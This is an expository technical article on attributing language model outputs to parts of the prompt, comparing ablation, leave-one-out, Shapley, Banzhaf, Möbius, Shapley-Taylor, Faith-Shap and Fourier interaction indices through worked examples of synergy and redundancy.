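# Attributing language model outputs to interactions among parts of the context

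## How parts of a prompt can act together

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the preceding text, called the context. The context usually contains more than a question. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists system instructions, user prompts, retrieved documents, earlier turns of dialogue, tool outputs and an agent's stored memory. Context attribution means trying to work out which of these pieces led to a particular output. It helps people check a statement against the passage it came from, or find the planted passage that made a system misbehave.

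Most attribution methods give each part of the prompt a separate score. This works when the parts act separately, but often they do not. Two documents may each contain half of an answer, or both may contain all of it, and a score for each document does not show how the model used them together. An interaction is the part of a group's effect that is not explained by adding up the effects of its smaller parts.

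### Removing pieces and measuring the change

A context element is any unit of the prompt that an experimenter can keep or remove. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) works mostly with sentences, but its definition covers anything from a word to a whole document. Ablation, or masking, means running the model again with chosen elements deleted or replaced by a placeholder. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where replacing "never" with a placeholder changes a sentiment classifier's score from positive to negative.

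Comparing ablations requires a single number for each. The value function, written $v(S)$, assigns one to every set $S$ of kept elements. For a classifier, the score of a class will do. For generated text the usual choice is the log-probability of the original output, which Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write as

$$v(S)=\sum_{t}\log P(r_t \mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},\,Q,\,S)$$

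where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the original response and $Q$ is the question. The model writes nothing new here. The experimenter feeds it the original response token by token, a procedure known as teacher forcing, and records how probable each token was given the reduced context.

This takes less compute than generating a fresh answer and comparing texts, and it can detect a fall in the original answer's probability, say from 0.9 to 0.6, even if the fresh answer would be word for word the same. The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a manageable sum. Kang and colleagues use a per-token version, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because regression suits an unbounded quantity better than a probability bounded between 0 and 1.

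Whether two parts of a prompt interact depends on the value function used to score the output, including its scale. Suppose an output has probability 0.8, removing either A or B lowers it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. In log-probability, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect, so there is no interaction. In raw probability, the separate drops add up to 0.8 but the joint drop is 0.6, so there is an interaction.

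### Causing an output and supporting it

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished two tasks that researchers had both called attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused it. Their causal examples came mainly from training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context. The distinction matters when a model misreads a passage and produces a false statement, because the passage caused the statement but does not support it.

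A model can also cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to produce it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer Berlin and cite a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from what it learned in training and attached the document afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment did not reflect real use of the document.

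Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this more directly. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it returned the false value and had relied on memory if it returned the original. Across six open models of 0.5 to about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims came from memory. This range is not directly comparable with the figure from Wallat and colleagues, who counted citations. On the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, close to the rate for claims from the passages. An automated check of whether the passages supported each claim separated the two groups no better than chance. The share of claims from memory depended on the size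 of the edit. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when the date was more than a century off.

Ablation tests cause directly. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one element, keeps all the others, and records the change in $v$. When Abbas and colleagues used leave-one-out to separate claims from memory and claims from context, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. They think redundancy explains the low scores. If the model can get the same value from another passage or from memory, deleting one passage changes little, whichever source the claim came from.

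Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found a similar result when they fine-tuned models on certain texts and then put those texts in the prompt. They adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as new to the model or already in its weights, and all four performed near chance, with the best scoring 0.52. They treat a near-zero score for a supporting passage as a failure of attribution, which seems too strong for ablation. By their own distinction between the effect of a passage's text and the role of the knowledge it carries, a near-zero score can be correct for the text, because deleting it changes nothing. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the passage was irrelevant, because for attribution the model's memory acts like another copy of the document, which ablating the prompt cannot remove.

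### Two opposite cases with the same scores

Suppose a prompt has two elements, A and B, and a value function equals 1 when the output appears and 0 when it does not. In one case, the output appears only if A and B are both present. In the other, A and B are duplicates, and either one is enough to produce the output.

The leave-one-out score for A is $v(AB)-v(B)$. When both elements are necessary, A and B each score $1-0=1$. When either suffices, each scores $1-1=0$.

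The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages an element's contribution over all orders in which the elements could arrive. For an element $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ elements,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Two elements, A and B, can be added in only two orders. When both are necessary, A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. When either suffices, A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. A's average contribution is 0.5 in both cases, and so is B's.

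The pairwise difference, $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\text{neither})$, separates the cases by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. It equals $1-0-0+0=+1$ when both elements are necessary and $1-1-1+0=-1$ when either suffices. A positive interaction is called a synergy, because the joint effect exceeds that sum, and a negative one is called a redundancy, because the elements overlap or can replace each other. The table also includes the case in which each element supplies half of the effect on its own.

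| Case | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Separate halves | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Shapley values alone do not distinguish these three situations, and a cleverer way of averaging would not help. In each row, A and B are interchangeable and the total effect is 1, so any rule that treats interchangeable elements alike and shares out the whole effect must give each 0.5. The Shapley value loses information about how the elements interact, but it keeps its theoretical guarantees. Those guarantees constrain the averaging rule and hold for any value function, so they hold even when documents interact and the value function is no longer additive, contrary to what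 Nematov and colleagues suggest.

Leave-one-out scores do differ across the three rows, but they are easy to misread. They add up to 2 when both elements are necessary and to 0 when either is enough, although the total effect is 1 each time. Two duplicates that fully determine the output both score zero, just like two elements that have no effect. With only two elements, an element's leave-one-out score minus its Shapley value equals half the pairwise difference, so the two scores together would reveal the interaction. With more elements, that gap combines every interaction the element takes part in.

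This difference matters when someone wants to prevent a harmful action by the model. If both elements are necessary for the action, deleting either one prevents it. If either suffices, both must be deleted, and testing them by deleting one at a time will make each seem irrelevant.

### Double negatives and repeated facts

The words "never" and "fails" each lean negative on their own, but together they form praise, which is an example of synergy. Kang and colleagues show that methods that score words individually credit positive sentiment to each word separately, which would mislead anyone who met either word in another sentence. Parts of a prompt interact in the same way when a question's answer combines facts from two documents. Some useful parts don't interact, though. In an example about Antarctic weather, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found two sentences responsible for a response, and removing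 both had an effect close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Redundancy arises whenever two retrieved documents state the same fact, or one document states it twice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such copies in MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDF files. For 19.5% of the usable test questions, they found an exact restatement of a necessary fact outside the place annotators had marked. For example, the answer to one question is 92, a percentage of voters. The annotators marked a chart on page 7 as the source, but the figure also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

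Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages and asked four models again. When they covered the marked source but left a copy visible, 76% to 94% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Between 41% and 56% stayed correct at that step but became wrong once the researchers covered every instance they had annotated. For those answers, a test that covers one source at a time would have classed the source as unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact it stated. The study had only 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose questions whose sources had copies, so the percentages describe such questions and not documents in general.

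They also ran ContextCite, which fits one weight per element to the results of many random ablations. A marked passage with copies scored about a third as much as a comparable passage without copies. All the copies together scored about as much as the passage without copies, so the 0.5-and-0.5 pattern also appears on real pages.

Some proposals deliberately give repeated material no credit. Sengupta and colleagues imagine a person who asks the way to a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says to take the second right, and the person turns left. They argue that a good explanation credits the first adviser and gives the one who repeated the advice close to nothing. But their own score counts only the information an element adds once everything else is known, and they prove that it gives two exact duplicates zero each, as leave-one-out does. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution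 Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same loss of credit among cooperating agents when every agent has an identical clone, because the clone can still do the work if the agent is removed.

Joint ablation, which removes two or more elements at once, reveals dependence that single removals miss. However, Yuan and colleagues point out that if elements A and B both state the same fact, removing A, B or both cannot show which copy the model used.

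### Too many combinations to test

Testing every subset of two elements takes four model runs. With $n$ elements it takes $2^n$ runs, which is about a million for 20 elements and roughly $10^{301}$ for 1,000, and a long prompt can contain more sentences than that. Testing only small groups still takes many runs, because 1,000 elements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. To explain a single output at ten runs a second, removing each pair once would take about 14 hours, and removing each triple once would take more than six months.

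Scoring each element separately takes far less computation than scoring interactions. Leave-one-out needs one run per element, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs fewer. If the higher-order effects of masking fade fast enough, it approximates every leave-one-out score in a number of runs that depends on the desired accuracy, not the prompt's length. But even an exact leave-one-out score is zero for a duplicated fact, because the other copy is still in the prompt.

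Checking only pairs can also miss a dependence. If three documents state the same fact, removing any two of them changes nothing, and only removing all three shows that the output depended on the fact. When the documents are instead added to an empty prompt, every pair has an interaction of −1, which indicates redundancy. The size of an interaction therefore depends on what else is in the context, and formal interaction indices differ in how they average over those other parts.

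Larger groups also occur in practice. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reworded trolley problem with one clearly correct answer, which GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got right only 8% of the time. A method based on Shapley values attributed the failures to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. A search for interactions identified a group of four words, made up of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. A prompt with 1,000 elements has about 41 billion possible groups of four.

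Nobody can test every combination of prompt parts, so the evidence for interaction methods is partial and comes from several sources. Theory can establish what an interaction score means and how many runs suffice under stated assumptions, but not whether real prompts meet those assumptions. Masking experiments test whether a simple model fitted to some ablations predicts the results of others. A model that predicts well is useful, though it may still divide credit oddly among duplicate passages. Experimenters can also plant the cause themselves and check whether a method finds the right group, but this makes the prompts more artificial. Studies of long contexts test whether a method remains accurate and practical to run with thousands of elements. Experiments on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, can show whether removing parts together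 catches attacks that single removals miss. Recorded agent runs are the closest to everyday use but the hardest to interpret, because deleting an early tool result from the record does not show what the agent would have done next without it.

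## How interactions are defined and measured in theory

One prompt can contain both synergy and redundancy. Suppose someone asks a model where the author of a certain novel was born. Sentence A names the author, and sentences B and C both give that author's birthplace. A model with no other information about the author produces the right city if A is present and at least one of B and C is. If the value function is 1 when the right city appears in the output and 0 otherwise, then $v(AB)=v(AC)=v(ABC)=1$, and the other five sets, including the empty one, have value 0.

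Single-element scores describe only part of this. Leave-one-out gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0, because the answer remains when either duplicate is removed. Shapley values average each sentence's contribution over the six orders in which the sentences could be added. A completes the answer in the four orders where B or C comes before it, while B completes it only in the order A, B, C, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both methods correctly rank A first, but neither shows that A is useless alone or that B and C can replace each other.

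The theory of interactions comes mostly from cooperative game theory, where the elements are called players and the value function is called a game. Given a game, an interaction index assigns one number to each group of players. There are several interaction indices, and they give different numbers even for these three sentences.

### The discrete derivative

All the indices start from the same quantity. Take a group $S$ and a set $T$ of other elements that are already in the prompt. The discrete derivative of $S$ at $T$ is

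$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

For a single element this is its ordinary contribution, $v(T\cup i)-v(T)$. For a pair it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup ij)-v(T\cup i)-v(T\cup j)+v(T),$$

which is the pairwise difference from the two-element examples, now with other text around the pair. It equals the amount by which the presence of $j$ changes the contribution of $i$. For three elements, the derivative is the amount by which the third changes the interaction of the other two, and it makes no difference which element counts as the third.

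In the birthplace prompt, the derivative of AB is 1 when C is absent and 0 when C is present, because C already gives the birthplace. The derivative of BC is 0 when A is absent, because the birthplace doesn't help without the author's name, and −1 when A is present. So B and C are redundant only in prompts that contain A. The derivative of ABC is −1.

For pairs, a positive derivative means synergy and a negative one means redundancy, but the sign can't be read this way reliably for larger groups. The joint derivative of three sentences is +1 if all three are necessary, but it is also +1 if they are exact copies and any one suffices. The pairwise derivatives distinguish these cases. With the third sentence absent, each pair has a derivative of 0 when all three are necessary and −1 when they are copies.

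### Empty prompts and full prompts

The simplest way to get one number per group is to fix the surrounding text. With no other elements present, the derivative is the Möbius coefficient, which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend:

$$m(S)=\Delta_S v(\emptyset)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}v(T),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T).$$

The second equation rebuilds the whole game from its coefficients. In the example, AB and AC have coefficients of 1, ABC has −1, and all others are 0. If $x_A$ is 1 when A is present and 0 when it is not, and likewise for B and C, the game is

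$$v=x_Ax_B+x_Ax_C-x_Ax_Bx_C.$$

When all three sentences are present, the first two terms add up to 2, and the −1 from the last term corrects the double count. The last term does not mean that the three sentences hurt the answer when they appear together.

To say why anyone should prefer one index to another, game theorists use axioms, which are conditions that a scoring rule must meet. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, began with three:

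- **Linearity.** If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so the scores for a response equal the summed scores for its tokens.
- **Dummy.** An element that adds the same amount whatever else is present gets that amount as its own score and interacts with nothing.
- **Symmetry.** Relabelling the elements does not change the scores.

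Any index that meets all three is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the group, the surrounding set and the whole game. These weights can be negative, but Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal ruled that out with stronger conditions in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. One requires that if no group up to a certain size ever has a negative derivative, no such group gets a negative score. Another extends the dummy axiom to "partnerships", groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. Under these conditions the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the group's derivative over possible surrounding sets.

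One further axiom, that a group's score must not depend on any element outside the group, singles out the Möbius coefficient. This independence is also a weakness, because a coefficient describes the effect of a few passages in an otherwise empty prompt, which may be unlike any prompt the model receives in use. Redundancy also produces many terms. For example, five copies of one fact have 31 nonzero Möbius coefficients, one for every possible group of copies.

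The opposite choice is to compute the derivative with every outside element present, $\Delta_S v(N\setminus S)$. This is the co-Möbius coefficient, and for single elements it is the leave-one-out score. In the example it is 1 for A, −1 for BC, −1 for ABC and 0 for everything else. Its additional axiom requires the score to come from the full prompt, whereas the Möbius axiom requires it to come from the empty prompt. In the example, starting from an empty prompt, A works with B and with C, and B and C do not interact, while starting from the full prompt, B and C are the only interacting pair.

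### Averaging over the rest of the prompt

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average over everything in between. With $n$ elements in all, $s$ in the group and $t$ in the surrounding set, they are

$$I_{\text{Shapley}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T),$$

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T).$$

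The Banzhaf index keeps each outside element independently with probability 1/2. The Shapley index first draws the number of outside elements to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. For single elements, these indices are the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each duplicate.

For AB, the only outside element is C, and the derivative is 1 without C and 0 with it, so both indices give 1/2. AC also gets 1/2, and BC gets −1/2. The two indices always agree on pairs when there are three elements, but they can differ in larger games. Suppose five passages state the same fact and any one suffices. Each passage has a Shapley value of 1/5. Its Banzhaf value is 1/16, because a copy matters only if the coin tosses remove the other four. Each pair of copies has a Shapley interaction of −1/4 and a Banzhaf interaction of −1/8.

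Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, gave one formula that covers all four indices. It takes the expected derivative when each element outside the group is kept independently with probability $x$. In the example, this is $1-x$ for AB and AC, and $-x$ for BC. Setting $x=0$ gives the Möbius coefficients, $x=1$ gives the co-Möbius coefficients, $x=1/2$ gives the Banzhaf index, and averaging uniformly over $x$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley index. Fujimoto and colleagues later proved that all indices meeting their conditions have this form and differ only in the distribution of $x$.

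Roubens and Grabisch derived both indices by adding a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the interaction of a group equals the score of the group without one member $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus that score when $j$ is always absent. The single-element scores therefore determine the scores of all larger groups. The Shapley index takes its single-element scores from efficiency, the axiom that they add up to the total effect $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

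The Banzhaf index replaces efficiency with the requirement that when two elements are merged into one, the merged element's score equals the sum of their two scores. If B and C are joined into one paragraph, the paragraph's Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of their separate values of 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of B and C were 1/6 each, which sum to 1/3. The Shapley credit for a fact can therefore depend on how the experimenter divides the text. Banzhaf credit can also change, since A's value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 after the merger.

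Neither index is efficient across groups. In the example, the total effect is 1, but the Shapley scores for singles, pairs and the triple add up to 1/2, and the Banzhaf scores to 3/4. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives more troubling cases. Suppose three features each add 1 to the output, and the output rises by a further $c$ when all three are present. The Shapley index gives each pair $c/2$, so the pair scores add up to $3c/2$, more than the whole bonus of $c$. If the output is 1 when all $n$ features are present and 0 otherwise, the pair scores add up to $n/2$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

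Their other example is a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least half of the features are present. Every pair has a Shapley interaction of zero. With three features, the triple has −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues think it unreasonable that a function consisting entirely of cooperation has no pairwise interaction. But the zero is an average of two opposite effects. When the third feature is absent, the pair forms a majority and has a derivative of +1. When the third is present, either member of the pair is enough and the derivative is −1. The example shows that two features can interact even when their score is zero, as Fujimoto and colleagues also warn, and that an analyst who measures only pairs can miss a lot.

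### Making the scores add up

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept linearity, dummy and symmetry, but replaced the recursive axiom with efficiency across all groups. The analyst chooses the largest group size to report, $k$, and efficiency requires the scores for all groups up to that size to add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. When $k=1$, only the Shapley value satisfies these four axioms. When $k>1$, many indices do, so they added a fifth axiom, interaction distribution. It applies to games that produce their output only when every member of a set $T$ is present, and it requires any smaller group inside $T$ to score zero unless that group has the maximum size $k$.

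The five axioms leave only the Shapley-Taylor index:

$$I^{k}_{\text{ST}}(S)=\begin{cases}\Delta_S v(\emptyset), & |S|<k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T), & |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

In the Shapley-Taylor index, groups smaller than the maximum order $k$ keep their Möbius coefficients. The coefficient of any group larger than $k$ is divided equally among the groups of size $k$ inside it and added to their own coefficients. With $k=2$, the −1 of ABC splits into three shares of −1/3. AB and AC get $1-1/3=2/3$, BC gets −1/3, and the single sentences get 0, for a total of 1. The name refers to the Taylor series in calculus. The lower orders correspond to derivatives at the starting point, here the empty prompt, and the top order corresponds to the remainder.

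One can also compute the pair scores by putting all elements in a random order, taking the pair's derivative among the elements that come before both of its members, and averaging over orders. Few elements tend to precede both members, so small surrounding sets dominate the average. In terms of $x$, the index's weight is $2(1-x)$.

Satisfying efficiency has two drawbacks here. A has a score of 0 even though the answer depends on it, because adding A alone to an empty prompt has no effect. A pair's score also includes shares of every larger interaction, so a large score at order two may not reflect any effect of the pair by itself.

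Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, objected to both problems and defined interactions through prediction instead. They fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the output from which elements are present. It adds up one score for every group that is fully present, up to a maximum order $\ell$:

$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2.$$

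The weights $\mu(S)$ determine which sets the surrogate must predict well. Tsai and colleagues proved that, with finite weights, linearity, symmetry and dummy leave a family with only two free parameters. Efficiency requires infinite weight on the empty and full prompts, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. All four axioms together leave one choice for the remaining sets,

$$\mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

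and the resulting index is Faith-Shap. At $\ell=1$ it is the ordinary Shapley value. In terms of Möbius coefficients, with $s$ and $r$ for the numbers of elements in $S$ and in a larger group $R$ that contains it,

$$E_S=m(S)+(-1)^{\ell-s}\binom{\ell}{s}\frac{s}{\ell+s}\sum_{R\supset S,\ r>\ell}m(R)\,\binom{r-1}{\ell}\Big/\binom{r+\ell-1}{\ell+s}.$$

At order two in the birthplace game, the pairs AB and AC each get 1/2, BC gets −1/2, and each single sentence gets 1/6. The surrogate built from these scores predicts the empty and full prompts exactly and is off by 1/6 on each of the six partial prompts. A surrogate built the same way from the Shapley-Taylor scores is exact on prompts with one sentence but off by 1/3 on each prompt with two, which makes its total squared error twice as large.

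In Faith-Shap, the meaning of a lower-order score depends on the maximum interaction order chosen. A's individual score is 2/3 when the maximum order is one, 1/6 when it is two and 0 when it is three, although the model and prompt are the same. When the maximum is two, all three sentences have the same individual score, so someone who looked only at those scores would conclude that the sentences were equally important. Only the pair scores distinguish A from the duplicates.

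Tsai and colleagues also describe Faith-Banzhaf, which gives all sets equal weight and replaces efficiency with a version of the merging condition. Its top-order scores equal the Banzhaf interactions. In the example, its surrogate starts from −1/8 for an empty prompt and gives each sentence 1/4. It misses all eight values by 1/8, including the full prompt's, but its total squared error is smaller than Faith-Shap's.

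### The Fourier coefficient

The Fourier transform splits the value function into parity patterns, each of which switches between +1 and −1 according to whether an even or odd number of a group's members are present. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, write it as

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}v(S),\qquad v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

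The coefficients in the example are 3/8 for the empty group, −3/8 for A, −1/8 for B and for C, 1/8 for AB and for AC, −1/8 for BC, and 1/8 for ABC.

The appeal of this choice is that the parity patterns are orthogonal, meaning that no two are correlated over all possible masks. No fairness axiom motivates it. Because of orthogonality, each squared coefficient is a separate share of the output's variance, and dropping a small coefficient loses little accuracy. Here A, B and C account for 11/15 of the variance, the pairs for 3/15 and the triple for 1/15. The best additive surrogate therefore reaches an R² of 0.73, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Adding pairs raises it to 0.93. An additive surrogate can thus score fairly well without capturing that A has an effect only in combination with another part, or that B and C are interchangeable.

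Orthogonality also limits the effect of errors. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search for sparse Möbius coefficients failed in practice because the Möbius basis amplified noise. This happens because the Möbius coefficient for a set of ten elements adds and subtracts 1,024 values, so independent errors in those values accumulate. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the values, so the errors tend to cancel.

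The sacrifice is readability. Fourier coefficients do not add up to the total effect, and their signs follow an awkward convention: a helpful single element has a negative coefficient, while a synergistic pair usually has a positive one. Rescaling removes the problem. Kang and colleagues derive

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}(T)=(-2)^{|T|}F(T),$$

so the Fourier coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction in different units. For AB this gives $4\times 1/8=1/2$, and for BC it gives −1/2.

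The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* instead gives the Banzhaf interaction as $-2F(T)$ for groups of every size, although Butler and colleagues cite the derivation by Kang and colleagues as their source. This formula is correct only for single elements. It gives −1/4 for AB, turning a synergy into a redundancy, and +1/4 for BC. For ABC it gives the right sign but a quarter of the true size. The table's Faith-Banzhaf row has the correct factor, $(-2)^{|T|}$. The mistake does not affect the search for interactions in *ProxySPEX*, which uses Fourier and Möbius coefficients, but anyone who copies the Banzhaf row into code will reverse the sign of every pairwise interaction.

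The Fourier form also explains why Shapley values failed to separate "both necessary" from "either suffices" in the two-element examples. The same table gives the Shapley value of element $i$ as

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Only groups of odd size appear in the sum. The two games have the same coefficients for single elements and opposite coefficients for the pair, so the pair's coefficients cancel.

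### Which index fits which question

The table collects the scores for the birthplace prompt. Its second column describes the surroundings in which each index evaluates a pair.

| Index | Other elements present | A | B and C, each | AB and AC, each | BC | ABC | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | Usually few | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −1/3 | – | 1 |
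| Shapley interaction | Every number equally likely | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | A coin toss for each | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 3/4 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | Usually about half | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | – | 1 |
| Co-Möbius | All | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Möbius coefficients are suited to studying what a few passages can do by themselves. Co-Möbius coefficients are better suited to deleting passages from a finished prompt, because they describe the effects of passages with the rest of the prompt in place. The Shapley interaction index is useful when no particular surrounding context is of interest and short and long contexts should count equally.

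The Banzhaf index and the Fourier coefficient suit predictions about prompts from which each element has been removed with probability one half. In a prompt with 1,000 elements, this nearly always leaves between 450 and 550, so these scores contain almost no information about nearly complete prompts. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap suit reports that must divide the whole effect among small groups of elements. Shapley-Taylor scores groups below the maximum size by their interaction in an otherwise empty prompt, while Faith-Shap adjusts those scores so that all the scores together predict the output better.

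### Sets instead of scores

For some purposes, a list of sets is more useful than any score. A sufficient set produces the output even when everything else is deleted. The smallest sufficient sets, those that are no longer sufficient if any part is removed, are AB and AC in the example. For preventing the output, a necessary set is one whose deletion stops the output. The smallest of these are A alone and BC.

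If adding text can never undo the output, the list of minimal sets of parts sufficient for the output and the list of minimal sets whose deletion removes it determine each other. To remove the output, a deletion must remove at least one part from every sufficient set. If the minimal sufficient sets are AB and AC, deleting A breaks both, as does deleting B and C together, but deleting B alone leaves AC intact. The lists can differ greatly in length. If an answer needs ten facts and the prompt states each one twice, there are 1,024 minimal sufficient sets but only ten minimal sets to delete, each containing both copies of one fact.

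Someone checking an answer would want the sufficient sets, since each is a complete piece of evidence. Preventing an output requires knowing which sets to delete, and it often helps to know more than one because some parts of the context may have to stay. For example, if A is part of the user's request and must stay, the only remaining option is to remove both B and C.

Möbius and co-Möbius coefficients are closely related to these lists. In a game with values of 0 and 1 where more text never hurts, each smallest sufficient set has a Möbius coefficient of exactly 1. Each smallest set whose deletion brings the value to 0 has a co-Möbius coefficient of 1 if its size is odd and −1 if it is even, so A has 1 and BC has −1. In both cases the remaining coefficient, on ABC, corrects for overlap. The correspondence is less clear for indices that average over surroundings. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices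 give AB and BC scores of the same size, although AB is sufficient and BC is not.

*ProxySPEX* includes a search for a set of this kind. For a chosen number $r$, it looks for the $r$ elements whose deletion changes the surrogate's prediction most. Butler and colleagues turn this search into a standard integer programming problem by rewriting the surrogate in Möbius form and replacing each product of elements with a yes-or-no variable. For the birthplace prompt with $r=1$ and an accurate surrogate, the search would return A. With $r=2$, deleting any pair stops the output, so the search could return AB and miss that deleting B and C without A also stops it. The set it finds also needs a test on the model itself, because the surrogate may be wrong.

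Using sets requires choosing a cutoff, because real outputs have probabilities. In the earlier example, deleting either of two elements lowers the output's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, and deleting both lowers it to 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, either deletion stops the output, but with a cutoff of 0.3, only deleting both does. A second problem is that adding text can undo an output. In the review with the double negative "never fails", deleting "never" stops the positive verdict, but deleting "fails" as well would presumably restore it. A set that stops the output can then lie inside a larger set that does not, and the two lists no longer determine each other.

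### Is the choice of index arbitrary?

A critic could say that interaction scores depend more on the analyst's taste than on the model, because the axioms that make the Shapley value unique for single elements do not give a unique index for pairs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) calls the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open question and counts three proposals that differ in their axioms. Each proposal restores uniqueness by adding a condition that supporters of the others find unnatural. Tsai and colleagues make this objection to both the recursive axiom and interaction distribution, but their own requirement, that scores come from a weighted regression, is also a choice.

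Interaction indices can also differ in sign. In one example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task. A person working alone produces nothing. In a group of two or more, each person adds one unit of output and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. For every pair, the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1, which suggests that the two people help each other. The Shapley index gives 0, which suggests no interaction, while Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and the Banzhaf index −0.113, which suggest that they hinder each other.

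One reply is to defend particular axioms. Fujimoto and colleagues agreed that the recursive axiom was "tailor-made" and replaced it with a condition with a plain meaning. If an experimenter cuts a sentence into two halves that are useless separately, the interaction between the halves should equal the score the whole sentence would have had. They proved that the new condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom, given linearity, symmetry and the partnership version of the dummy axiom.

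The condition matters in practice for text, which is often divided into elements for convenience. If sentence A is split into two such halves, their Shapley interaction is 2/3, the same as A's Shapley value, and their Banzhaf interaction is 3/4, the same as A's Banzhaf value. At order two, the Shapley-Taylor index gives the halves 1/2 and Faith-Shap gives them 0.7, although both gave the whole sentence 2/3 at order one. These results are a strong answer to the charge that the recursive axiom is only a technical device. They are not a reason to prefer the Shapley index over the Banzhaf index or the reverse, since both satisfy the condition.

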